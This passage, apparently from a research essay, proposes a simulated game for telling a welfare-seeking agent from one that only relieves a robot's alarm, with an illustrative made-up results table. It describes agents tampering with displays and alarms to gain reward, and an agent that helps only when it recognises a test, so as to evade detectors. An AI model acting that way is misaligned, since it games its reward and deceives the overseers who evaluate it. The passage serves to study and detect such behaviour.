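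The researchers also record the battery's true level, which the agent can't see and the reward doesn't use. The agent gets some clues that it can't alter, such as how long ago the robot last charged. Without them, an agent that cared about the robot could not tell a full battery from a false display.

The numbers below are made up to show what the results might look like. They are based on a robot's battery ending at 90% if the agent helps and at 10% otherwise.

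| Condition | Relief-seeking agent: how often it helps | True battery level | Welfare-seeking agent: how often it helps | True battery level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping is easy, all shortcuts are hard | 95% | 86% | 95% | 86% |
| Helping is easy, leaving is easy | 20% | 26% | 94% | 85% |
| Helping is easy, switching off the alarm is easy | 15% | 22% | 93% | 84% |
| Helping is easy, resetting the display is easy | 10% | 18% | 95% | 86% |
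| Helping is hard, all shortcuts are hard | 70% | 66% | 60% | 58% |
| Helping is hard, resetting the display is easy | 5% | 14% | 59% | 57% |

Both agents help less when helping is hard, so a low helping rate there doesn't distinguish them. The useful comparison is between rows that differ only in how hard a shortcut is. When resetting the display becomes easy, the relief-seeking agent's helping rate falls by 85 points, while the welfare-seeking agent's stays the same.

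The first row also checks competence. An agent that rarely helps even when helping is easy and the shortcuts are hard may be indifferent, or may not have learned the game, like Heath's agent with a trained overseer. Researchers should also include some robots with faulty displays. An agent concerned with the battery itself should fetch a charger for a robot that last charged two days ago, even if its display reads "full", but not for a robot that charged an hour ago and reads "empty".

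Simulated runs are easy to repeat, so these experiments can be larger than Batson's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in helping from 95% to 85%, researchers would need about 140 runs in each condition. They should also train many agents separately, because repeated runs of one agent show only what that agent learned. Some agents should have access to the shortcuts from the start of training and others only afterwards, since a habit of helping may survive one condition but not the other.

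Researchers could use the same game to compare the repairs. Agents penalised for changing the display or the alarm should reset them less often but may leave the room more. Agents trained with MONA might stop preparing shortcuts several turns ahead but still reset the display when that takes one turn. Each group's average reward would hide these differences, but the battery levels would show whether a repair led agents to help the robot or only to switch shortcuts.

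### An agent that recognises the test

An agent could defeat the test by helping whenever it recognises the game and taking shortcuts everywhere else. Suppose that it helps 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its observed rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5%,

which looks much more like the welfare-seeking agent than the relief-seeking one. A game with the same four options and a robot that never matters again would be easy to recognise.

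If training penalises shortcuts only in situations that resemble tests, the agent can learn to avoid them only there, without any plan to deceive. Uesato and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to evade a detector during training, so that its developers believe the tampering has stopped. A developer who trains ten agents and releases the one with the best test results could cause the same problem, because that agent may be the one that recognises tests most reliably.

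To make this harder, researchers could keep the test results out of both training and the choice of which agent to release. They could also hide the choice in ordinary work. For example, an agent that manages a company's repairs might receive a complaint about a cold flat, and could send an engineer, close the complaint or ask the tenant to withdraw it. The researchers would measure the flat's temperature with a thermometer the agent could not reach. If the agent helped less in the disguised tests than in the obvious ones, that would be a warning, though an agent that recognised both kinds of test would pass both.

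Agents in small grids receive only a few numbers at each step, so they have little way of recognising a test. A language model could recognise one more easily, since its training text probably includes descriptions of experiments like Batson's.
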